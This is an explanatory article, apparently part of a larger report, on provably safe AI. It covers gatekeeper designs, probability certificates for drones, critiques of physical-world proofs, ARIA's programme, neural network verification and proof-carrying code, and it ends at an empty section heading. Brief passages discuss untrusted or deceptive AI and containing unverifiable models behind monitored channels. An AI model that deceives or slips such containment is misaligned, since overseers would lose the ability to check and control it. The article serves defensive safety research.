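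In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and separately to fine-tune a leading model on the rewritten data. He hopes to show that deception decreases and that the models are no less capable than others of the same size. The experiments would test whether contextualisation works and whether a network can distinguish "people say X" from "X" on subjects where its training data contains almost nothing but claims. They would not measure $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$.

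## World models and verifiers for actions in the physical world

LawZero's Guardrail would rely on a neural network to judge actions. Many of the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI would rely instead on a world model, a description of the world that people can read and dispute. A verifier can use this model to show that the AI meets its specification even if the AI remains a black box.

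The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where an exact description isn't feasible, the model should allow for more than can actually happen rather than leave out something that can. A proof about a drone still holds if the model includes gusts stronger than any that occur, but it may not apply to the real drone if the model ignores gusts.

Engineers could instead try to read the AI's own decision rules and prove properties of them. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model will often be easier to understand than those decision rules, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that this has to be tested in each field.

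### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models scientists have written | Ordinary language, read by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
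| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas an AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
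| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known error after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three verifier levels enough for a strong guarantee. A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 9 bound relative to a level 1 simulator applies to the simulator, and nobody can inspect how it differs from the world.

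Level 5 world models suit rules that concern only the system itself, such as a limit on the length of a program's output. They can't support a rule such as "never injure anybody", because for almost any action there is some possible world in which it injures somebody. Level 4 would need enormous computation. Models of human behaviour may not be able to go above level 2 or 3, since a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI and probably wouldn't be readable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect designers to mix levels, with rigorous models of a robot's sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

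### How a gatekeeper works

In 2024 Dalrymple described how to build such a system, in the original thesis of the ARIA programme that Ammann now directs. He called the result a "gatekeeper". The work goes in this order:

1. Experts and AI assistants write the world model and the specification together. People review every change, as programmers review code.
2. Another AI trains a controller and searches for a certificate. The certificate has to show that, from every starting condition in a stated set, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some percentage $p$.
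3. A proof checker, which engineers have itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
4. The controller goes into use only if the certificate passes.

Dalrymple would limit the AI systems that help with the world model to roughly human ability, but let the ones that search for proofs be far more capable than people. This is sensible because the checker can detect a faulty proof but not a false premise in the world model.

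One variant also checks each action just before the controller takes it. The system has a backup controller whose only job is to bring it to a safe state. For a drone, the backup might fly to open ground and land. Before each action, the verifier must show that the backup will very probably still be able to recover afterwards. If it can't show this in time, the backup takes over. The backup can recover at the start, and the main controller may take only actions that pass this check, so by induction the backup should be able to recover at every step. But each check allows a small risk that it can't, and over a long task these risks can add up.

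The backup also takes over when observations no longer fit the world model. Switching off a car in traffic would be dangerous, so in Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example the backup follows a smaller set of core rules, based on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The weaker assumptions are essential because a backup that assumes a dry road will not help if black ice invalidates the main controller's model of braking.

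### A certificate for a one per cent risk

The 2024 thesis lists several kinds of certificate that could prove such bounds. One kind uses a function $V$ that gives every state a number, which works as a danger score. It must meet three conditions:

- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of $V$ after the next step is no higher than its value now.

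A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises. If $V$ meets these conditions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $V$.

To see why, we can follow the system until it reaches an unsafe state or $N$ steps have passed. Let $q$ be the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within $N$ steps. The final value of $V$ is at least 1 if it does and at least 0 otherwise, so the average final value is at least $q$. The average never rises above its starting value $V(s_0)$, so $q \le V(s_0)$. This is true for every $N$, so the bound has no time limit.

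Suppose a drone takes off two metres from a power line and flies away to a landing pad. At each step it moves one metre further from the line with probability 10/11, or a gust pushes it one metre closer with probability 1/11. Let $V = 10^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the line in metres. At the line, $V = 1$. After one step, the average is

$$\tfrac{10}{11} \times 10^{-(d+1)} + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 10^{-(d-1)} = 10^{-d}\left(\tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{10}{11}\right) = 10^{-d}$$

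which is the same as before. The drone starts at $d = 2$, where $V = 0.01$, so the chance that it ever hits the line is at most 1%.

Finding $V$ is harder than checking it, which took one line of algebra. A real drone's state includes its speed, tilt and battery charge, so anyone is unlikely to guess a suitable formula. Ammann wants AI systems to train neural networks to serve as $V$. The difficulty is then proving that a network meets the three conditions everywhere.

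Some tasks also don't allow a bound without a time limit. A drone that has to hover forever within eight metres of the line will eventually meet eight gusts in a row and crash. For a limited task, designers can let the average of $V$ rise slightly at each step and add those rises to the bound. With the same $V$, a drone that the controller holds at eight metres starts at $V = 10^{-8}$, and the average rises by at most about $0.8 \times 10^{-8}$ per step. Over 10,000 steps, the drone's chance of hitting the line is at most about 0.008%.

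### When the world model is slightly wrong

The same method shows what happens if the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that, in every state, the true probability of any set of next states differs from the model's by at most $10^{-6}$. $V$ lies between 0 and 1 here, so the true average of $V$ after a step can exceed the modelled average by at most $10^{-6}$. Over 10,000 steps this can add up to

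$$10{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.01$$

or another 1%. The bound for the first drone goes from 1% to 2%. For the hovering drone it goes from 0.008% to about 1%, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the model, and a better controller would hardly help.

Dalrymple and colleagues reach the same figure by a different argument. If a model has probability at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this bound is about 99%.

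They also suggest verifying the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. Over a period of 1,000 steps, the same model error adds only 0.1%. Over ten such periods, the total is again 1% unless the designers improve the model between periods.

Errors this small are hard to notice. If the model omits an event that happens once in a million steps, observers would need about three million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A monitor that compares observations with the model will catch a broken sensor or a storm, but not an error this small.

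The calculation also requires the error to be small in *every* state the system can reach, but engineers mostly measure it in typical states. An AI that searches for the controller that performs best in the model may well find one that depends on states where the model is wrong. In that case, a low average error over ordinary flights gives little protection.

### Unknown probabilities

One remedy is to let the world model return a set of probability distributions for the next state instead of a single one, as Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition allows. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set. This accommodates both what economists call risk, where the odds are known, and Knightian uncertainty, where they aren't.

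For example, suppose the drone's designers know only that the chance of a gust is somewhere between 0 and 1/6. The old certificate fails at 1/6, because the average of $10^{-d}$ now rises. But $V = 5^{-d}$ works for the whole range. With gust probability $g$, one step multiplies it on average by

$$5g + \tfrac{1}{5}(1-g) = 0.2 + 4.8g$$

which is at most 1 whenever $g \le 1/6$. The drone starts at $5^{-2} = 0.04$, so the guarantee is now 4% instead of 1%. The designers have paid for their ignorance with a weaker guarantee, but it holds whichever value in the range is correct, even if the wind changes within the range during the flight.

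Modellers can treat people in the same way. Nobody can give accurate odds that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, but modellers can list everything the pedestrian might do and require the car to be safe in each case. The drawback is again caution, because if they assume that anyone on the pavement might jump into the road at any moment, the car will have to crawl past pedestrians.

This approach covers only errors inside the set. If the true chance of a gust is 1/4, or a bird flies into the drone, the guarantee no longer applies. A set wide enough to include everything would usually give no useful guarantee, so someone still has to use evidence to decide what to leave out.

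### Can a proof be about the physical world?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of these plans. He mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that at best they can guarantee things about rough approximations of the world over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the failure risk to software, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk in place.

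Omohundro, who had argued alongside Tegmark for provably safe hardware, replied with the example of the world's five million bridges. Engineers design them with explicit rules and models whose limits they understand, and many have lasted for centuries. A proof checker could confirm that a new design follows the rules, so buyers would not have to trust the designer.

A critic answered that the rules work because bridge builders want their bridges to stand. Somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is not robust against powerful adversaries, which is why he wants better models. This problem matters for gatekeepers because an untrusted AI can't be assumed to have good intentions.

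Proofs about physical systems can also hold for much longer than Dickson allows. Omohundro's example is a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, which obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. Its energy is $E = \frac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \frac{1}{2}kx^2$, and

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0$$

The energy never changes, so we know without simulating the motion that a weight released from rest ten centimetres from its resting point will never swing further than that. Energy serves the same purpose here as $V$ did for the drone. Another critic doubted that anything so simple exists for complex neural networks. Omohundro accepted that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but he would constrain what they can do instead.

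His appeal to fundamental physics is less convincing. He argued that an accurate model is possible in principle because physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. But a proof needs a model that someone can compute with, and nobody can calculate from that theory how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely instead on approximations that they have checked by measurement.

Choosing a world model's level of detail is difficult. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro asked how much it would be worth to have designs that guarantee protection against such failures. A critic replied that a proof based on the ship's circuit diagram would be easy, because power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail, while a proof based on the physics of every component would be impossible. At a level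 of detail between these two, an engineer has to list the ways the power can fail, and the proof covers only those. Omohundro answered that designers can't prevent all physical failures but can bound their probability and limit the damage.

A formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions, shows what this approach can realistically achieve. The researchers, who published it in 2015, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. They used simulation to examine further the problems that the proofs had uncovered. The guarantee is about a model, as Dickson says, but the model is close enough to real flight to make the work worthwhile.

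In reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because a verifier has to bound the results of everything the AI might do, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. People also might not be able to read the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

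### Machines that cannot make dangerous DNA

The sharpest dispute concerns machines that synthesise DNA, which can cost only a few thousand dollars. The genome of smallpox is public. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens among the easy early projects. Elsewhere they make a very different proposal, for an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

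Dickson attacked the more ambitious proposal, arguing that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people is to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A defender of the programme objected that Dickson was refuting an impossible version of the idea, and that the actual proposal was to ask narrower questions. The paper contains both versions, so the objection is only partly fair.

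Omohundro's own version doesn't need any biology. The machine would make only sequences that a regulator had approved with a cryptographic signature. If anyone opened the machine to get round the check, sensors would detect the tampering and erase its keys. The three possible guarantees need very different world models:

| What the proof would show | What the world model has to include |
|---|---|
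| Nothing the machine makes can hurt anybody | Human biology, and whatever customers do with the DNA |
| The machine makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | The list, a rule for comparing sequences, and the machine |
| The machine makes only what a regulator has signed | The signature scheme and the machine |

Dickson is right that nobody can now prove that a machine's products are harmless. A machine could feasibly refuse sequences on a list, but an attacker could change a listed sequence slightly, or order harmless-looking fragments and join them later. Requiring signatures closes those gaps because the machine refuses everything that nobody has approved, which would stop people from simply printing smallpox. However, the committee that makes the biological judgment can make mistakes, and the requirement doesn't affect older machines that lack the check.

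Dickson also objected that a probabilistic guarantee would be of little interest here. If a machine produced a pathogen 1% of the time when asked, an attacker could ask 100 times and succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A useful guarantee against deliberate misuse has to hold for every input, including those an attacker would choose. The signature check can meet that standard if the cryptography is secure and the hardware works as the model predicts.

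Software raises the same issue. One critic accepted that programmers could prove a program meets its specification, but asked how they could prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database on the internet. The programmers would need a model of every system the program might contact. In practice, they could make the proof possible by restricting which systems the program may contact and what it may send, although this would make the program less useful.

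### Measurements, modellers and the machine on the bench

A gatekeeper's certificate covers a whole set of starting conditions, which weakens Dickson's objection that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain, but the proof about the infusion pump required only that a patient's clearance rate times volume be above some minimum. Designers need the risk to depend on a few quantities they can measure or bound.

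Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never spread misinformation. Its answer may end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so the designers can't say whose minds they would have to model. Even a real photograph can mislead when somebody shows it out of context. Dickson's objection holds for harms like these, which include many that people fear most from general-purpose AI.

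Dickson expected AI to help decisively only once it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. He was too pessimistic about proofs. Omohundro reported experts' forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone shows that those forecasts were not too bold. But Dickson's main concern was modelling and specification. Language models can already draft world models as probabilistic programs, but only experiments can show whether the drafts are accurate, and faster drafting doesn't shorten experiments on bodies or power grids.

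Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof is about the machine in front of them. The wiring may differ from the design, or the factory may have added a back door. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concluded that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Omohundro hopes to handle much of this checking with tamper-proof hardware and trustworthy records of each component's origin.

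In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann says that one of the programme's open challenges is giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question rather than another. She points to supply-chain security and to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm a claim without seeing the secret information behind it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's research agency ARIA has made the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, with a budget of £59 million. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that was more effective and more robust than current practice. Full use of the system in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. Possible fields included balancing an electricity grid, designing clinical trials and managing supply chains.

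Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI systems only behind gatekeepers until the world was safe enough to do otherwise. A chart in a revised thesis, which he wrote before Ammann took over, shows his reasoning as a simplified game with assumed numbers. In the game, people at first expect this route to take 30 years of research and to deliver 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, which makes cooperation unattractive. If a demonstration changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become a rational choice.

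The plan had three parts: a common mathematical language with a proof checker, machine learning, and applications. For the machine learning, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for certificates and train controllers that are easy to verify. The revised thesis also relaxed the standard of proof for this work to allow verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so an estimate that becomes correct only in the long run could qualify.

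ARIA funded teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary progress would soon produce many of the skills the programme had meant to develop. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not choose any of the teams. When he mentioned this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

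ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world, though projects already under way could finish. The team for one of these, on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. According to Ammann's programme page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might withhold high-risk models from open release, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved false.

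Ammann's May 2026 thesis sets out the new direction. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and wants to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents build and check formal models and proofs. For example, its database could reject any new theorem without a valid proof, and would store certificates next to the world models they depend on. If a certificate failed, the counterexample would feed into the next search.

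Applications now begin with cybersecurity. A decade ago, a US defence research programme called HACMS put formally verified software, including seL4, on real vehicles, among them a helicopter with people on board. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a similar demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

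This choice is reasonable because a model of a computer program can be much more accurate than a model of a hospital or a city, so Dickson's objections are weakest here. But the change leaves the original claim largely untested. No prototype has shown that gatekeepers for the physical world work at the scale Dalrymple proposed, and ARIA did not change course in response to a failed one. The programme ends in 2027, and the 2026 thesis keeps these gatekeepers as a later goal, in the form of a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify together.

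ARIA's first call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA has since opened another, in which teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. According to the latest version of Ammann's programme page, ARIA will name the winners of the first call in the coming months.

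## Proofs about neural networks, software and hardware

A certificate for a drone covers the real drone only if its parts behave as the world model assumes. The controller is often a neural network, ordinary software passes its decisions to the motors, and both run on a chip. Engineers have proved a great deal about software and chips but much less about neural networks, which nobody can understand by reading them.

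### Pushing ranges through a network

A neural network is a long calculation made up of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these functions is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To verify a network, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and which outputs would be unsafe. The verifier must prove that no input in the range produces an unsafe output, or find one that does. Testing can't rule out unsafe outputs, because even a small range contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

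The simplest method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with a separate neuron for each term and x between 0.9 and 1.1. Each term is also between 0.9 and 1.1, so the method calculates that the difference is between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The true difference is always 0. The computed range is sound, since it contains every value that can occur, but it is loose because the method ignores that both terms come from the same x. If the output has to stay below 0.1, this method can't prove that it does.

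One remedy is to keep track of where each number came from. If we write x as 1 + 0.1ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1, both terms equal 1 + 0.1ε and their difference is exactly 0. Researchers call sets in this form zonotopes. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs:

$$x_1 = 1 - \tfrac12\varepsilon_1 - \tfrac12\varepsilon_3, \qquad x_2 = 1 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_2$$

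Each input is between 0 and 2, so adding their ranges bounds the sum between 0 and 4. The $\varepsilon_1$ terms cancel, which narrows the bound to between 1 and 3.

The bend in a ReLU causes more trouble when its input could have either sign. If x is between −1 and 1, simple ranges put ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1. A better method keeps each ReLU between two straight lines, (x + 1)/2 above and αx below, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The difference is then at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. This upper bound can reach 1 when α = 0, but it is always ½ when α = ½. By symmetry, the difference is between −½ and ½.

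To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. Both terms are 0 if x is negative and equal x if x is positive, so the difference is always 0. Splitting always works for ReLU networks, but with 30 uncertain neurons there may be $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion. The leading tools therefore search for good values of α and split only when necessary.

### What current tools have verified

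Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the July 2026 round, in which 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of the networks were:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable within a given region |
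| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the network's advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its scale |
| Predictor of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Among others, that small changes in sensor readings have limited effects |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

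The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The first researchers to work on ACAS Xu needed between seconds and days for each problem, and some of their runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds.

Some of the problems bear directly on gatekeepers. The task is to prove that a neural network can serve as a danger score, like V in the drone example, throughout a region of states. So far these networks are tiny, with at most about 4,000 parameters, and the systems they describe have two to six state variables.

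The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its makers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But nobody has proved its code correct, and verifiers do give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool that was wrong once in every 16 answers would have scored zero.

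The organisers can catch a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. A certificate that a small proof checker could confirm would solve this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal. Even with such a certificate, most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real chips round their results, so an input very close to the boundary may be proved safe but still be unsafe on the chip.

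Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories. When its developers trained it to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, it labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the label robust for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

### How far this is from "does not deceive"

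*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) remarked that nearly all the work in the field concerned small changes to images. The range of problems has since grown, but each is still expressed as inequalities between a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Nobody has such a formula for deception. It would have to refer to what the model has worked out, what it tells someone, and what that person will believe as a result.

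The problems in the competition that come closest to honesty are about recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters uses them to decide whether the question is of this kind. The researchers collect rewordings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers, and a chatbot that recognises the question could still lie.

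Size is another obstacle. Russell gave the size of ChatGPT's model in 2023 as 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the small vision transformers. Faster tools would help with size but wouldn't supply the missing formula.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The tools above don't use information about how a network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether using this information makes proofs require less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, what algorithm it has learned.

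Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it is attending to.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs and gives its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof in two stages. They first showed that, because of how attention averages its inputs, a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the sequences made from them. They then replaced groups of sequences with a single worst case, using the finding that larger numbers receive more attention whatever the last number is.

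| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases from the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick deals with the problem illustrated by ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Suppose one part of a network contributes y, which is between 0 and 10, and another contributes 10 − y. The total is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues move the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking worst cases, which in this example gives exactly 10.

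Shorter proofs thus gave weaker guarantees, but understanding how the network worked reduced some of the loss. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee also tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine symmetries, such as the rotations of a tetrahedron. There too, a more complete explanation led to shorter proofs of better bounds than earlier explanations had.

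The obstacle to larger networks is noise, the many small effects in a network that fit no explanation. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the error after layer $l$ as

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the new error in each layer and $K$ is the most by which a layer can magnify an existing one. (In general both differ from layer to layer.) If $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and about 10 million after thirty.

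Researchers had to write all the earlier proofs by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared set of features. The method gives useful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. The researchers also found that they could train a crosscoder so that one feature accounts for most of each neuron's input, which reduces one source of error.

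An explanation can also cover only the part of a network that matters for some behaviour, which researchers call a circuit. They usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead give the circuit and the full network the same input and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Here the verifier does have to subtract two nearly identical calculations. In tests on vision networks, circuits from the usual methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the new circuits provably matched it over a whole range of inputs.

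For safety, the kind of guarantee matters as much as its strength. A proof that a network is right 95% of the time on random inputs gives little protection against an attacker, who will look for the other 5%. The circuit proofs hold for every input, but only within small ranges.

### Replacing the network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid proving things about neural networks by not using them in the finished system. They argue that networks owe their success to how they learn. A small change to a network's parameters makes it slightly better or worse, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a small change to a Python program usually just breaks it. Once the network has found a good algorithm, that advantage is gone, and ordinary code could run the algorithm just as fast. They propose to:

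1. train a neural network to do the task;
2. have another AI system study the network and rewrite what it has learned as ordinary code;
3. prove that the code meets a specification written by people;
4. run the code and discard the network.

This has an important advantage over compact proofs. The code replaces the network, so nobody has to prove that the two behave alike. If the translation loses something, the system may work less well, but the proof still covers the code that runs.

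In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Tegmark described a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool turned the network into a Python program. They rewrote the program in Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents a fully automatic method for extracting simple algorithms of this kind, and calls it a modest first step.

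Nobody has done anything similar for a large language model. Tegmark expects that most of such a model's parameters store facts and that researchers could separate out the small part that makes up the algorithms. If he is right, the facts would go into a database as axioms for people to test, and only the algorithms would need proofs. The noise that Gross and colleagues found even in a one-layer network suggests that the separation won't be clean. Unlike addition, pedestrian detection is also hard to specify, so even perfectly readable code for it would leave nothing definite to prove.

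Tegmark and Omohundro also considered having a language model write the verified code directly. They worried that turning all its knowledge into code might require an AI as capable as a human, which would come too late. Direct writing has since progressed much further than extraction for programs that people can specify.

### What verified software used to cost

The seL4 team finished its first full proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, one person could verify fewer than 450 lines a year, so people rarely verified anything except small, critical programs.

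HACMS, the US defence programme that put seL4 on a helicopter, limited the effort by verifying only some of the software. Its engineers used seL4 to isolate the flight software from an ordinary, unverified Linux system. Professional attackers who began with full control of the Linux system still couldn't interfere with the flight.

The same approach could contain an AI model that nobody can verify. The proof would cover the software around the model, showing for instance that the model's parameters can leave the machine only through one monitored channel. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists to rank ways of securing AI systems. Proofs of security properties, such as that data can't be copied without authorisation, ranked ninth for importance.

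### How AI has changed the cost

Language models can now write a program and its proof together. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications. For each one, the model had to write code and a proof that Lean would accept. It could search Lean's mathematical library and revise its work after seeing the errors. With up to 50 model calls per task, it solved 95% of the tasks. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests, drawn from modern code.

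Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a larger project. Working evenings and weekends for five weeks with ordinary AI subscriptions, Hickey directed a group of AI agents that produced:

- a compiler for a small instruction set, with proofs about its control structures, in 5,067 lines of Lean;
- a program that runs several tasks at once, and applications for it, in 11,001 lines;
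- tools for checking the chip design, in 4,251 lines;
- the design of a working processor, which went to a factory with other small projects.

Hickey never reviewed a proof, because Lean checked them all. No incorrect proof entered the record, but Lean and the agents' checks on each other caught over 250 other errors, such as claims that were stronger than the measurements supported.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look more impressive than it is. Hickey has worked on formal methods for decades, and the compiler is much simpler than one for C. Only part of the chip was verified. In the first submitted version, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells (32%) came from designs that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Even so, until recently, work on this scale would have taken a team of experts several years.

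Most of the human effort now goes into the specification. Before anyone writes code, Hickey's agents check a plain-language description of the goal for gaps and contradictions. After proving a theorem, they restate it in simpler terms, and Lean confirms that the simple version follows from the full one. The simple version may therefore leave out some of what the agents proved, but it can't claim more than they proved.

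### Code that carries its own proof

A proof helps the developer who has it. Other people who want to run the program also need a way to check the proof. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for this purpose, and it works in four steps:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only memory addresses 1000 to 1999.
2. The developer derives from the program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy, proves the formula and attaches the proof.
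3. The computer derives the formula again from the program it has received, and a small proof checker tests the proof against it.
4. If the proof passes, the program runs.

Suppose a program reads address 1000 + i for every i from 0 to 9. The formula states that 1000 + i is between 1000 and 1999 for all those values, which is easy to prove. If someone changes the program so that i goes up to 5000, the formula becomes false and no valid proof exists. If they only raise the limit to 20, the formula is still true, so the changed program may pass the check, but it is still safe. The owner doesn't need to know or trust whoever wrote the program.

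In his Senate testimony, Russell proposed building such a check into hardware. He wants machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe", whereas today's machines run anything they don't recognise as malicious. At first the chip might only check for the digital signature of an approved developer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would carry its own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard of this kind, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems.

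### Who writes the safety policy?

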